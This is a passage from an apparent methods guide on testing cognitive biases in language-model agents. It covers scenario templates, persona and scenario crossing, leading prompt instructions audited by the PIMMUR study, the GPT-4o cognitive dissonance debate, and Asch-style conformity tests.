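To test a bias in many situations, researchers usually generate scenarios from templates, as Malberg and colleagues did, and give the agent a role in each. Both the scenario and the role can change the result.

### From template to dataset

To make a template, the experimenter takes a human experiment, keeps the part that should cause the effect, and replaces the surrounding details with gaps, called slots. For the anchoring test, a template might read:

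> You are a [role] in [place] and have to [action]. Your [relation] reads out a number from a random-number generator: [anchor]. Is the percentage of local households that own a bicycle higher or lower than that? What is your estimate?

With ten entries each for role, place, relation and action, there are 10,000 ways to fill the template for each anchor. The experimenter's rule for choosing among them should give the low-anchor and high-anchor versions the same details. It should also exclude nonsensical combinations, such as a judge with a patient, which software will eventually produce if it draws every slot independently. CogMir, a framework for testing biases in agents, keeps its roles and scenarios in separate datasets, which makes them easy to recombine.

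*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) used templates to test 45 models for eight biases. One template concerns a craftsman who wants to know the average weight of a construction tool. Software filled each text slot with a phrase picked at random from that slot's list and calculated numbers from formulas, which could specify a range or refer to a number already in the scenario. Each of the 220 templates produced 25 scenarios, for a total of 5,500.

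These scenarios cover only 20 to 40 different situations for any one bias. For example, a carpenter wondering about a hammer and a roofer wondering about a drill face the same problem. A flaw in a template affects all 25 scenarios made from it.

### Who writes the scenarios

Psychologists wrote Knipper and colleagues' templates. Other researchers have language models write the scenarios and ask people to review them, or adapt real records.

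| | Psychologists | Language model with human review | Real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for each scenario | Low, apart from the review | High where records need selecting and editing |
| Variety | Limited by the writers' time | Many topics, but often similar plots | Limited to what somebody recorded |
| Realism | Depends on the writers' knowledge of the setting | Plausible but often generic | High for each case, though the set may be unrepresentative |
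| Risk of copying textbook cases | Moderate, since the writers know them | High, since the model has probably read them | Low, but the model may have read a published record |

Knipper and colleagues avoided using language models in the writing to protect the test's validity, and they acknowledge the burden this puts on experts. Malberg and colleagues used GPT-4o for this.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues also relied on a model for *MindScope* (2024). The static part of their dataset has 5,170 open-ended questions on 72 biases, and the dynamic part has scripts for conversations in more than 100 scenarios. For the static part, they collected classic examples from Wikipedia and the literature and used GPT-4 to write new questions and scoring criteria from them. Three experts in cognitive science then reviewed the questions and criteria.

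The dynamic part covers only ten biases, chosen because they suit a multi-round conversation. The tested model plays the Subject, another agent called the Confederate tries to induce the bias, and a Moderator asks neutral questions. This format can test biases that develop over several decisions and are easy to miss with a single question.

The dynamic part also gives the experimenter less control. In the static part every model answers the same text, but in the dynamic part the agents compose their lines as they go, so one model may face a more persuasive Confederate than another. Supervising agents correct participants who depart from the script. If they also correct the Subject, they could alter the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

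A model is more likely to recognise a case based on a classic example. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* compares a textbook version of Asch's group-pressure experiment, in which participants match the lengths of lines, with a version that uses invented strings of symbols. When the prompt named the experiment and described the agent as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the wrong majority in 46% of trials on the textbook version and 4% on the invented one. A dataset of textbook cases would have greatly overstated this model's conformity. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 97% and 86%, so the material mattered much less.

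Using a model to write scenarios makes it easy to keep only those that show a disparity. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a model wrote scenarios intended to reveal differences in how agents with different personas make decisions. If a scenario showed no significant disparity, the model received the scenario, the measured disparity and the p-value, and wrote a new one. Suppose there is no real disparity, each attempt has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the model gets five independent attempts. The chance of at least one statistically significant result is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

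Such a search is useful for finding situations where an agent discriminates, but not for estimating how often it does so. The experimenter should rerun each selected scenario on fresh data and report how many scenarios the model discarded.

Using real records avoids invented plots but requires a lot of preparation. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, wanted cases of a spinal-cord disorder for a simulated surgery department. They started with 167,034 published patient summaries, found 545 with a keyword search, and narrowed those to 20. They left out the titles, which often reveal the treatment. A language model deleted the surgeons' decision and everything after it, and a program checked that the model had only deleted text.

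Of the 20 patients, 19 eventually had surgery, so the cases could not be used to test how an agent handles an ordinary mix of referrals. The agents may also have seen the published outcomes in training. This matters less when every condition uses the same cases, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment, because an agent could recall the outcomes in any condition.

### 45 models and 2.8 million responses

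Knipper and colleagues wrote each of their 5,500 scenarios at five levels of detail, making 27,500 prompts. They ran 25 models at one temperature and 20 models at several, for a total of 2,887,500 responses.

Averaged over the eight biases, the share of answers consistent with the bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. The researchers scored answers against a key instead of comparing them with answers to a version without the trigger, so these shares are not effect sizes. Random choice among three options, one of which counts as biased, would give a share of 33%.

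The answer key is also debatable in places. One question describes Benjamin, who dresses casually and has tattoos, and James, who dresses formally, and asks which is more likely to be a photographer. The key counts "Benjamin" as biased and "It could be either" as unbiased. But if photographers dress casually more often than other people do, Benjamin is more likely to be one. The question tests for representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by resemblance to a stereotype. This bias had among the highest rates of supposedly biased answers, but some of those answers may be reasonable inferences from weak evidence.

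Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers. The seven Qwen2.5 models are fairly comparable apart from size because they belong to one family. The share of their answers consistent with a bias fell from 57% at 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 41% at 3 billion and 31% at both 32 billion and 72 billion. Knipper and colleagues' main figure for the effect of size, 39.5%, equals the gap between o4-mini and the smallest Qwen model, which differ in much more than size. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the levelling-off may not apply to current ones.

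Adding detail to the prompt reduced the average share from 39.0% to 34.5%. The share fell most for availability bias, in which an event seems more likely because an example comes easily to mind, from 27.8% to 12.9%. But overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character and neglecting circumstances, rose from 33.3% at the lowest level of detail to 47.7% at the third. This rise of 14.4 points is larger than the 8.8% in the paper's abstract.

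However, the more detailed prompts often told the model to be objective, accurate or fair, so the improvement may come from that instruction rather than the details. Adding the same instruction to the shortest prompt would separate the two effects.

### Crossing roles with scenarios

Suppose an experimenter tests a nurse who has to allocate vaccines and a shopkeeper who has to clear old stock. The nurse has a framing score of 40 points and the shopkeeper has a score of 10. It would be tempting to conclude that nurses are more susceptible to framing, but the scenarios differ as well as the roles. The solution is to cross them, which means testing every role in every scenario. With invented results:

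| Framing score | Vaccine scenario | Stock scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 40 | 14 |
| Shopkeeper | 36 | 10 |

The nurse scores 4 points higher than the shopkeeper in each scenario, and the vaccine scenario scores 26 points higher than the stock scenario for each role. Most of the original 30-point difference therefore came from the scenario.

Each score requires both a gain and a loss wording, so even this small design needs eight prompts. Testing the roles on only one wording would cost less, but it could not show whether a role changes the bias. For example, a nurse who takes the sure option 80% of the time under the gain wording and 40% under the loss wording has a framing score of 40. If a bolder persona lowers those rates to 60% and 20%, the score is still 40, so the persona has changed the nurse's decisions but not the framing effect.

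*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) crossed ten personas with three stories, in which the agent investigated a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft. All three had the same four stages and the same kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. Each story had seven scenarios, and each of three models ran every pairing of persona and scenario three times, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

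The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in agents' reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the detective story. Personas still mattered within a story, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across them. Wang and colleagues measured habits of investigation, not cognitive biases, and the ratio depends on which stories and personas they chose. Even so, an experimenter who gave each persona its own story could easily mistake the effect of the story for a personality difference.

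The same problem can arise when the language of the prompt varies with the persona. Lin describes a 2025 experiment in cultural psychology by Li and Qi, who prompted simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. A difference between the two groups could come from the assigned nationality, the language, or both. Language alone could plausibly cause a difference, because a model's Chinese and English training texts differ in more than vocabulary.

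Lin's remedy is to add a Chinese persona prompted in English and an American persona prompted in Chinese, so that language and identity vary independently. If the two personas give the same answers as each other in each language, but both answer differently when the language changes, the supposed cultural difference is an effect of language.

The added conditions can imply more about the participant than the experimenter intends. A Chinese participant answering in English may suggest a student abroad or an employee of an international company, much as a high price suggested a different market in Gui and Toubia's shopping experiment. The experimenter can state in every condition that the participant lives in their home country and speaks both languages fluently, though this would limit the conclusions to bilingual people.

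### Information, stereotypes and dispositions

Telling an agent that it is a doctor may lead it to use relevant knowledge, such as how common a disease is. Using such base rates is good judgement, not bias. But a role can also lead the agent to act on a stereotype, such as that farmers are bad at card games, or assign it a disposition, as "cautious doctor" does. Any of these could change the agent's answers, so experimenters need different checks for each.

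Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, tested professional roles on fixed medical cases. They used the records of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and 201 routine cases. Five medical language models decided whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The prompts differed in only one sentence, such as one telling the model it was an emergency physician.

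The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points on the routine ones. Combining the cases largely hid both effects. The effect of the role depends on the scenario (an interaction), so an average over scenarios would be misleading.

The results don't show that the role gave the models expertise in emergencies, because a model that simply answered "emergency" more often would also do better on the emergency cases and worse on the routine ones. The role may also have implied that the patient was already in an emergency department, where serious illness is more common. To test this, an experimenter could state the setting and the base rates in every prompt. If the role then made no difference, its earlier effect came from the information it implied.

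The natural way to test an agent for stereotypes is to assign it roles unrelated to the task. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) gave three models 23 personas based on gender, religion, job, and race or origin. The tasks included a card game, household chores in a simulated home, and database queries. The largest drop in score was DeepSeek V3's in the card game, from 71.2 without a persona to 45.0 as a person from Africa.

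Such changes vary across models in ways that are hard to reconcile with a single stereotype, although Cao and colleagues interpret them as evidence of stereotypes. In the card game, a white persona raised DeepSeek V3's score by 5.8 points and lowered Qwen3's by 23.8. The 26.2-point drop is also the largest of up to 345 differences between a persona and the baseline (23 personas, five tasks and three models), and the largest of so many usually overstates the true effect.

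Each persona came with a short opening exchange in which the assistant accepted the role, but the baseline had no such exchange. GPT-4o-mini scored 78.2 in the card game without a persona and between 59.1 and 70.9 with each of the six personas for race or origin. Part of this drop may come from the opening exchange rather than the identities. A placebo persona, such as "you are a person", would show how much.

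The gender results for household chores look more like a stereotype. GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 88% of the baseline with a male persona and rose to 108% with a female one. However, the published household scores change in steps of two points, which suggests there were only 50 tasks. If so, the model failed three more tasks than at baseline with the male persona and two fewer with the female one.

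Agents' assigned dispositions have produced the largest effects on decisions. In Bai and colleagues' simulated surgery department, seven agents discussed the 20 spinal cases. The researchers generated the initial case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word, changing only the prompts for the deputy and the chair, who made the decision. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs without a persona, 93% with an autocratic one and 2% with an avoidant one. The personas mainly affected the timing of surgery, since most of the remaining decisions called for further tests with surgery still planned. In a smaller comparison, switching to another model changed these shares by only 3 to 20 percentage points.

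These prompts came close to specifying the decision. They included instructions for the autocratic chair to rule quickly and for the avoidant chair to prefer the non-operative option. Bai and colleagues therefore also wrote versions that described only personality, without mentioning treatment, tests or the patient's family. With these versions, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant persona kept 76%, which implies immediate surgery in roughly 78% and 15% of runs, respectively. Some of the remaining effect may still come from the model following instructions, because the description of the autocratic chair included a tendency to stop weighing further evidence.

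The wording of a disposition also determines whether its effect carries over to other situations. Wang and colleagues rewrote a sociable persona to remove "conversation" and "discussion", words that directly matched the action of talking. The average correlation between the persona's behaviour in different stories fell from 0.22 to 0.01, though this may be partly because the new version used obscure phrases such as "dialogic sense-making". Abdullahi and colleagues found that even "bold" and "cautious" had inconsistent effects. The cautious physician treated more cases as emergencies than the bold one in some models and fewer in others.

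None of these experiments measured whether a disposition changes a classic cognitive bias, but *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between a buyer agent's assigned personality and its susceptibility to a seller's anchor. Every p-value was above 0.1, which does not rule out a small effect.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports a much larger effect on framing. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120b without a persona had a framing score of 0.619 on the disease problem. Adding one sentence that described the agent as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others" changed the score to −0.319, so the agent now preferred the sure option under the loss wording. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the score was close to zero with or without this persona. An agent described as comfortable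 disagreeing may do the opposite of what the textbook predicts when the prompt names the experiment.

The usual ways of scoring can hide such a reversal. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) defines a persona's benefit as the absolute bias without it minus the absolute bias with it. This formula counts the change from 0.619 to −0.319 as an improvement of 0.30, even though the score moved by 0.94. Reporting both signed scores is better.

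Some effects may appear only with a persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models without a persona did not reproduce human motivated reasoning, the tendency to favour a conclusion one already wants. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with a neutral persona showed little support for messages that used persuasion techniques, while partisan personas polarised the models' responses. An experimenter who tests only partisan agents cannot tell whether the model is partisan or is following its instructions, so the experiment also needs agents without a persona.

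A strong disposition can also keep the trigger from changing the agent's behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* includes a test of reciprocity in which a scripted peer asks the agent for costly help, sometimes after doing it a favour. Agents described as warm and cooperative always agreed, and skeptical ones almost never did, whether or not they had received the favour. Only agents without a persona could show an effect of the favour, and its direction varied between scenarios.

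## Keeping the prompt from dictating the behaviour

If a prompt tells agents to favour news that fits their beliefs and they do so, the experiment has measured whether they follow instructions rather than whether they have the bias. Some published prompts are almost this direct. Others steer the agent less openly, as when Bai and colleagues told their avoidant chair to prefer the non-operative option. An agent's own earlier answers can also steer it, because they stay in the conversation and become part of the next prompt.

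### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies that used language-model agents to simulate social behaviour. The studies were reported in 350 papers between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six criteria. The table shows what a study needed to pass each one and the pass rate among studies that gave enough information to judge.

| Criterion | What a study needed to pass | Passed |
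|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have an assigned background, personality, role or similar attribute | 85.4% |
| Interaction | What one agent does affects what another agent sees | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents act over several rounds and retain something from earlier ones | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out from the instructions what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
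| Realism | The researchers compare the results with data on people, not just with a theory | 36.1% |

Language models did most of the coding. They extracted facts from each paper, such as whether the agents kept memory between rounds, and fixed rules converted those facts into passes and failures. For Minimal-Control, six models read each study's prompts alongside its stated goal and judged whether anything in the prompts could steer agents towards that goal. A study failed if at least three of the six models found such steering. For Unawareness, the same models had to name the experiment from its instructions, and they succeeded in 65.2% of cases.

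Of the studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion and only 2.4% passed all six. The first figure combines different kinds of failure, and some of them are not faults in a bias test. An anchoring test that asks each agent a single question automatically fails Memory, although the agent has nothing to remember. A study without human data fails Realism. That failure matters for claims about human society, which are the audit's main concern, but not for a company testing its own purchasing agent.

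On average, the six models flagged 50.6% of the prompts as steering the outcome, but they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%.

To check these judgements, the auditors compared them with human verdicts on 33 simulations from 20 randomly chosen papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

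A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The six models averaged 0.49, a moderate level, with a range from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If a model and a human each flagged half the prompts, they would agree on half of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed on about 75%. With only 33 simulations, each kappa could be wrong by about 0.3 in either direction.

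At least one kind of error inflates the count. The models often flagged personality traits as steering, even though their instructions allowed personas and the human coders accepted them. However, the two models that agreed best with the humans flagged 45% and 52% of the prompts, close to the average. "Roughly half" is therefore a reasonable estimate, but a ranking of research fields by these scores would be much less reliable.

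### The deletion test

The audit's definition of a leading instruction is more useful to an experimenter than its totals. An instruction is leading if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. A simulation of rumours needs the instruction to "interact with neighbors", because no rumour can spread otherwise, but it can run without an order to "act skeptical".

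The six models did not apply this test. They were prompted to judge whether the instructions steered the agent, not whether the simulation could run without them. This may explain some of the lowest pass rates on Minimal-Control, such as 5.9% for persuasion and debate and 13.3% for hidden-role games like Werewolf. An agent can't play a werewolf, for example, unless it knows it should hide its identity. The auditors acknowledge that it would be more accurate to test whether each experiment runs without a given sentence, but they could not do this for 576 studies.

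If the experimenter deletes the random 80 from the city planner's bicycle question, the agent can still estimate bicycle ownership, but the anchoring effect will disappear. Taken literally, the test would therefore rule out the anchor and every other treatment, since a treatment is supposed to cause the effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* avoids this by allowing an anchor in an anchoring study but not an added instruction such as "pay attention to this item". The test should apply to instructions about how to respond, not to the information whose influence the experimenter wants to measure.

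The comparison question, "Is the percentage higher or lower than 80?", is a borderline case because it is an instruction, and deleting it would probably weaken the anchoring effect. But it doesn't tell the agent to answer near 80, and the control can keep the question with Xs in place of the number.

Whether a personality trait in the prompt is leading depends on the research question. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund that benefits everybody. Making most agents highly selfish would be leading in a study of how agents generally play, but not in a study of how selfish agents play. Similarly, the prompt in the bicycle test could safely describe the agent as outgoing, but describing it as "easily swayed by first impressions" would almost dictate the result, unless the experimenter wanted to study the effect of that description.

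The easiest case to judge is an instruction to "demonstrate confirmation bias", the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and doubt the rest. The agents could discuss the news without this instruction, so it would be acceptable only in a study of whether agents can imitate the bias on request.

Guessing from a prompt how agents would behave without a particular sentence is easy but unreliable. An experimenter with one prompt can instead delete the sentence and run the simulation again. It is also useful to run a placebo version, which replaces the sentence with a neutral one of similar length. If two sentences encourage the same behaviour, the experimenter should also delete both at once, since either may be enough to produce the effect.

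### Fake news without the bias instruction

The auditors did this for a 2024 simulation of fake news by Liu, Chen and colleagues. Its prompt reminded the agents that people often show confirmation bias and told them to "demonstrate a similar tendency". In the re-run, 30 agents with different ages and personalities discussed a news story for 20 rounds, and two of them started with the false version. In each round, every agent talked to three others, summarised what it had heard and decided whether to believe the story. The auditors ran each version of the prompt three times on each of six stories, making 18 runs per version, all with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

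With the original instruction, 56.1% of the agents believed the false story at the end, compared with 32.8% without it, a difference of 23.3 points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). When the auditors reworded the prompts and repeated the comparison, the difference was 16.1 points, so the result does not depend on one exact wording.

The published statistics are inconsistent. A t-value of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom implies a p-value of about 0.0004, but the reported p-value is 0.011. A test of two independent groups would give roughly the reported p-value, whereas 17 degrees of freedom suit a test of 18 matched pairs. Chance is an unlikely explanation with either p-value. The number of stories is a bigger concern, because three runs of the same story are not three independent pieces of evidence about fake news.

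False beliefs still spread after the instruction was removed. Nearly a third of the agents ended up believing the story, up from two out of 30 at the start. The outcome varied with the subject. For false scientific claims, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, all the agents disbelieved the claim within five rounds in nearly every run without the instruction.

The share of believers also probably does not measure confirmation bias. An agent that initially doubts a story and follows the instruction should become harder to convince, yet the instruction increased belief. According to *The PIMMUR Principles*, agents repeated the instruction in their reasoning and then endorsed the story. They may have taken the remark about human bias as a hint that a realistic human would be gullible. To test for confirmation bias, an experimenter could give agents prior beliefs either for or against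 the story, show both groups the same evidence, and compare how much each group's beliefs change.

### Messages passed along a chain

Leading instructions can also hide an effect. In CogMir's message-passing experiment, each agent received a message and passed it to the next agent in its own words. The prompt's instruction to do this "as accurately as possible" discouraged the distortion that such an experiment is meant to detect.

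The auditors re-ran the experiment with three prompts: the original, the original without its request for accuracy, and one asking the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Each prompt was tested on 100 chains of 15 agents, with five chains for each of 20 texts. A separate model scored how much of the meaning survived, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Without the request for accuracy, the meaning decayed faster. The difference was statistically clear but modest, at 0.011 per transmission. If that rate held throughout, the difference would reach about 0.15 by the end of the chain.

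The auditors found no significant difference between the neutral prompt and the one that asked for inaccuracy (p = 0.079), and they treat this as a sign that agents distort messages naturally. But the estimated difference was 0.044 with a wide margin of error, so the test can't establish that agents behave the same way under both prompts.

More importantly, the neutral prompt still told agents to use their "own words", a phrase that would fail the deletion test. Without it, an agent could pass the message along by copying it exactly, and there would be no distortion to report. The distortion that remains after the correction therefore comes from repeated paraphrasing. Testing whether agents distort messages without being pushed would require deleting that phrase too.

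Whether the prompt should ask for accuracy also depends on the comparison. If the researchers want to match a human experiment whose participants were asked to be accurate, removing that request from the prompt would make the comparison worse.

The auditors re-ran simulations from five papers. Their corrections sharply reduced the reported effects in simulations of social balance and herd behaviour, but made little difference in a simulation of how friendship networks grow. There, a few agents gained a great many connections whether newcomers saw everyone's number of friends or had to talk to people first.

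These results cannot be used to estimate what share of published effects would remain after correction, because the auditors chose only papers that broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness, claimed a resemblance to human behaviour, and had released their full code. The fake-news and message-passing re-runs also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so the sizes of the changes may not apply to current models.

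### Writing a theory into the agent

Researchers sometimes put the mechanism into the prompt on purpose. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues built agents around psychological theories, including cognitive dissonance. This theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs, attitudes and actions conflict, and may change an attitude to relieve it.

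In one simulation, which copies a famous experiment, an agent called Priya spends 30 minutes turning pegs on a board, finds it tedious, and is then offered $5 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Before each action, the software puts a series of questions to the model, which summarises Priya's situation, lists some of her attitudes and beliefs, and looks for a conflict among them. If the model finds an important conflict, the software records that Priya feels discomfort. The model then proposes three ways to resolve the conflict, such as changing an attitude, and picks one, which the software stores in her memory.

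Agents built this way reproduced the classic attitude changes in three experiments. Without the questions, the same model, Gemma 2, showed no attitude change in any of them. The questions therefore fail the deletion test, but Matyas and colleagues wanted to find out whether the theory, written out as a procedure, is enough to generate the behaviour, so the questions are the treatment. The result would be misleading only if it were used as evidence that language models experience dissonance of their own accord.

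Even as a test of the theory, the simulations' agreement with the textbook is weaker evidence because Matyas and colleagues adjusted them by hand until the expected effects were stable. For example, they first had every agent wait in the same café before the experiment. This caused unplanned conflicts for agents whose personalities did not suit a café, so they let each agent start somewhere that fitted its character. They describe this tuning openly and regard it as a way to discover conditions not stated in the original theories. A stronger test would be to run the final set-up on an experiment that they had not used for tuning.

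### An essay about Putin

Unlike Gemma 2, GPT-4o apparently did not need a written theory to change its attitudes. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write an essay of about 600 words that presented Vladimir Putin as either a good or a bad leader. Control conversations had an essay about the normal distribution instead. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked four questions about Putin, each with a seven-point scale.

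The first experiment had 50 conversations for each type of essay. GPT-4o rated Putin higher after a positive essay than after the control essay, and lower after a negative one. Lehr and colleagues recognised that context alone might explain this, since 600 words of praise could make further praise more likely.

In their second experiment, with 900 conversations, Lehr and colleagues therefore varied whether the model had a choice. In the choice version, they told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had enough of one kind and needed more of the other. In the order version, they told it to write a particular kind. Human participants in such experiments tend to change their attitudes mainly when they believe they chose to write the essay, but the researchers expected the choice to make no difference to a machine.

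The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Order | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was ordered to write them and 2.32, about a third wider, when it was given a choice. Choice had the same kind of effect in both directions after the researchers allowed for the control essays. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but deny that this implies consciousness or free will.

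Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 scale points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. Lehr and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi and confirmed the result.

These shifts are large, but the comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Lehr and colleagues call their effects enormous by human standards because the standardised gap between positive and negative essays reached 4.18 when the model had a choice. This gap is the difference in means divided by the spread of ratings within each group. Repeated conversations with one model probably vary much less than the opinions of 150 different people, so the same shift in scale points produces a much larger standardised effect.

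The pattern also differs from the human one. GPT-4o's ratings shifted a lot under direct orders, a condition in which dissonance theories predict little change in people. About three-quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that context may explain this part and base their argument on the remaining quarter.

### The objection and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject this division. A model responds only to the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, and the sentence offering a choice is part of that text. In their view, an effect of choice is therefore another context effect and does not require a self.

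They also repeated the first experiment three times with a new condition, in which the user supplied the essay. They did this in the ordinary chat window, through the API, and with the entire exchange pasted into a single message. Ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay every time, whoever had written it.

This is good evidence that the ratings can move without the model writing the essay. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the choice experiment, so they did not test the result that Lehr and colleagues rely on. A shift in every condition also doesn't rule out a bigger shift after the model's own essays.

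In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say they never claimed GPT-4o was sentient, only that it mimics human dissonance. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

The disagreement is partly about what "context effect" means. In the narrow sense, it means that positive words lead to more positive words. The choice result counts against this, because the order names the required side three times while the choice prompt mentions both sides, so the order should have had the larger effect. Cummins and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any influence of the text on the output. No experiment with prompts could refute a context effect in that sense, so the broad definition doesn't help determine whether a model treats its own choices differently from other text.

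The choice result is also weak because the two prompts differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The prompt that orders the essay adds the phrase "I insist" and drops the explanation that the researchers need more essays of one kind. GPT-4o may have given less weight to an essay written for a pushy requester, or been influenced by a polite requester who gave a reason. Neither reaction requires the model to regard the essay as its own.

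Lehr and colleagues checked whether the choice prompt produced more persuasive essays. They had Claude 3.5 rate 600 essays for their view of Putin, their clarity and how satisfying their arguments were. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. This makes differences in quality a less likely explanation, though a few ratings cannot capture everything that differs between two sets of essays.

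### A control that could settle it

A better experiment would use the same essays in every condition. The experimenter could have the model write positive and negative essays in advance, then insert them into new conversations. In half the conversations, the essay would appear as if the agent had just written it, and in the other half the text would say that another model had written it. The request would vary in only one phrase, such as "you may choose which side to argue" or "we have chosen which side you will argue". Both versions should have the same tone and give the same reason for wanting the essay.

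Suppose the experimenter measures the gap in Putin's rating between positive and negative essays. These are invented predictions, in scale points:

| Essay credited to | Request | If the wording matters whoever wrote the essay | If only the agent's own choice matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Choice | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The agent | Order | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Another model | Choice | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Another model | Order | 1.1 | 1.1 |

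The original experiment covers only the top two rows, where the predictions are identical. The predictions differ in the third row. If offering another model the choice widens the gap just as much, the agent is responding to the wording of the request. If the offer widens the gap only when the agent itself received it and supposedly wrote the essay, the wording alone does not explain the effect.

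It would also be useful to add a condition in which the experimenter requests the essay but asks for the ratings before the model writes it. A request for a positive essay might suggest that the user admires Putin, and the model might adjust its ratings to please the user. Lehr and colleagues told the model to ignore the essay partly to prevent this, but telling a model to ignore something doesn't guarantee that it will.

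A similar control has worked in a simpler setting. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave the open model Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They then offered it advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final answer. In some conversations the model could see its first answer, while in others the experimenters had replaced it with "xx".

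Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the prompt credited the first answer to another model, the rates were similar, at 33.2% when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Seeing the first answer therefore had little influence unless it was presented as Gemma's own, so the effect cannot be explained only by a visible "b" making another "b" more likely.

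This result makes the position of Lehr and colleagues more plausible than Cummins and colleagues allow, since at least one model distinguishes its own earlier statements from those of others. But it concerns a different model and a factual question, and it does not involve choice. Such a distinction also would not show that the model has anything like a self, because speakers in the training text usually stick to what they have said, and a model could learn to continue that pattern.

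Under either interpretation, the practical problem is that an agent's first answer in a conversation may influence its later ones. Lehr and colleagues avoided this for their four questions about Putin by asking each one from the same point in the conversation, so the model never saw its other ratings. When the agent needs a memory of earlier rounds, the experimenter can instead replace one remembered answer with its opposite in some runs and measure how much the later behaviour changes.

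## Simulating the group

Conformity means moving one's answer towards the answer others give. To test an agent for it, an experimenter needs a group, or at least text that describes one. The form of that text can affect the result as much as the group's opinion does.

### Asch's experiment

Most conformity tests copy an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), each volunteer joined a group whose other members secretly worked for Asch. The group looked at a line, and each person in turn said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. On 12 of the 18 trials, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer spoke.

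The 50 volunteers gave wrong answers on about 32% of those 12 tests, and some did so on 11 of them. A majority of three was enough for the full effect. When one helper gave the right answer, the error rate fell to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026).

In Asch's conformity experiments, people hardly ever misjudged the lines when they were alone, so he could attribute most of the errors they made in a group to its influence. Many tests of agents use harder questions, where a changed answer has more possible explanations.

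### Three ways to simulate a group

The simplest way to simulate a group is to state its choice in the prompt, with a sentence such as "Seven other participants chose B". CogMir's herd test works this way. The experimenter can set the exact size of the majority and keep the rest of the prompt the same. But the sentence leaves out who the others are, why they chose B and whether they decided independently.

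Another method uses scripted peers, who answer one after another before the agent's turn. The experimenter decides the order, the tone and whether anybody dissents. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) turns Asch's experiment into this kind of dialogue, which removes the eye contact and stray remarks that critics thought might have influenced his volunteers. In one version, each peer gives a randomly chosen answer. This is a good control because the agent reads just as many answers but has no majority to follow. However, scripted peers cannot react to the agent, so it cannot persuade them.

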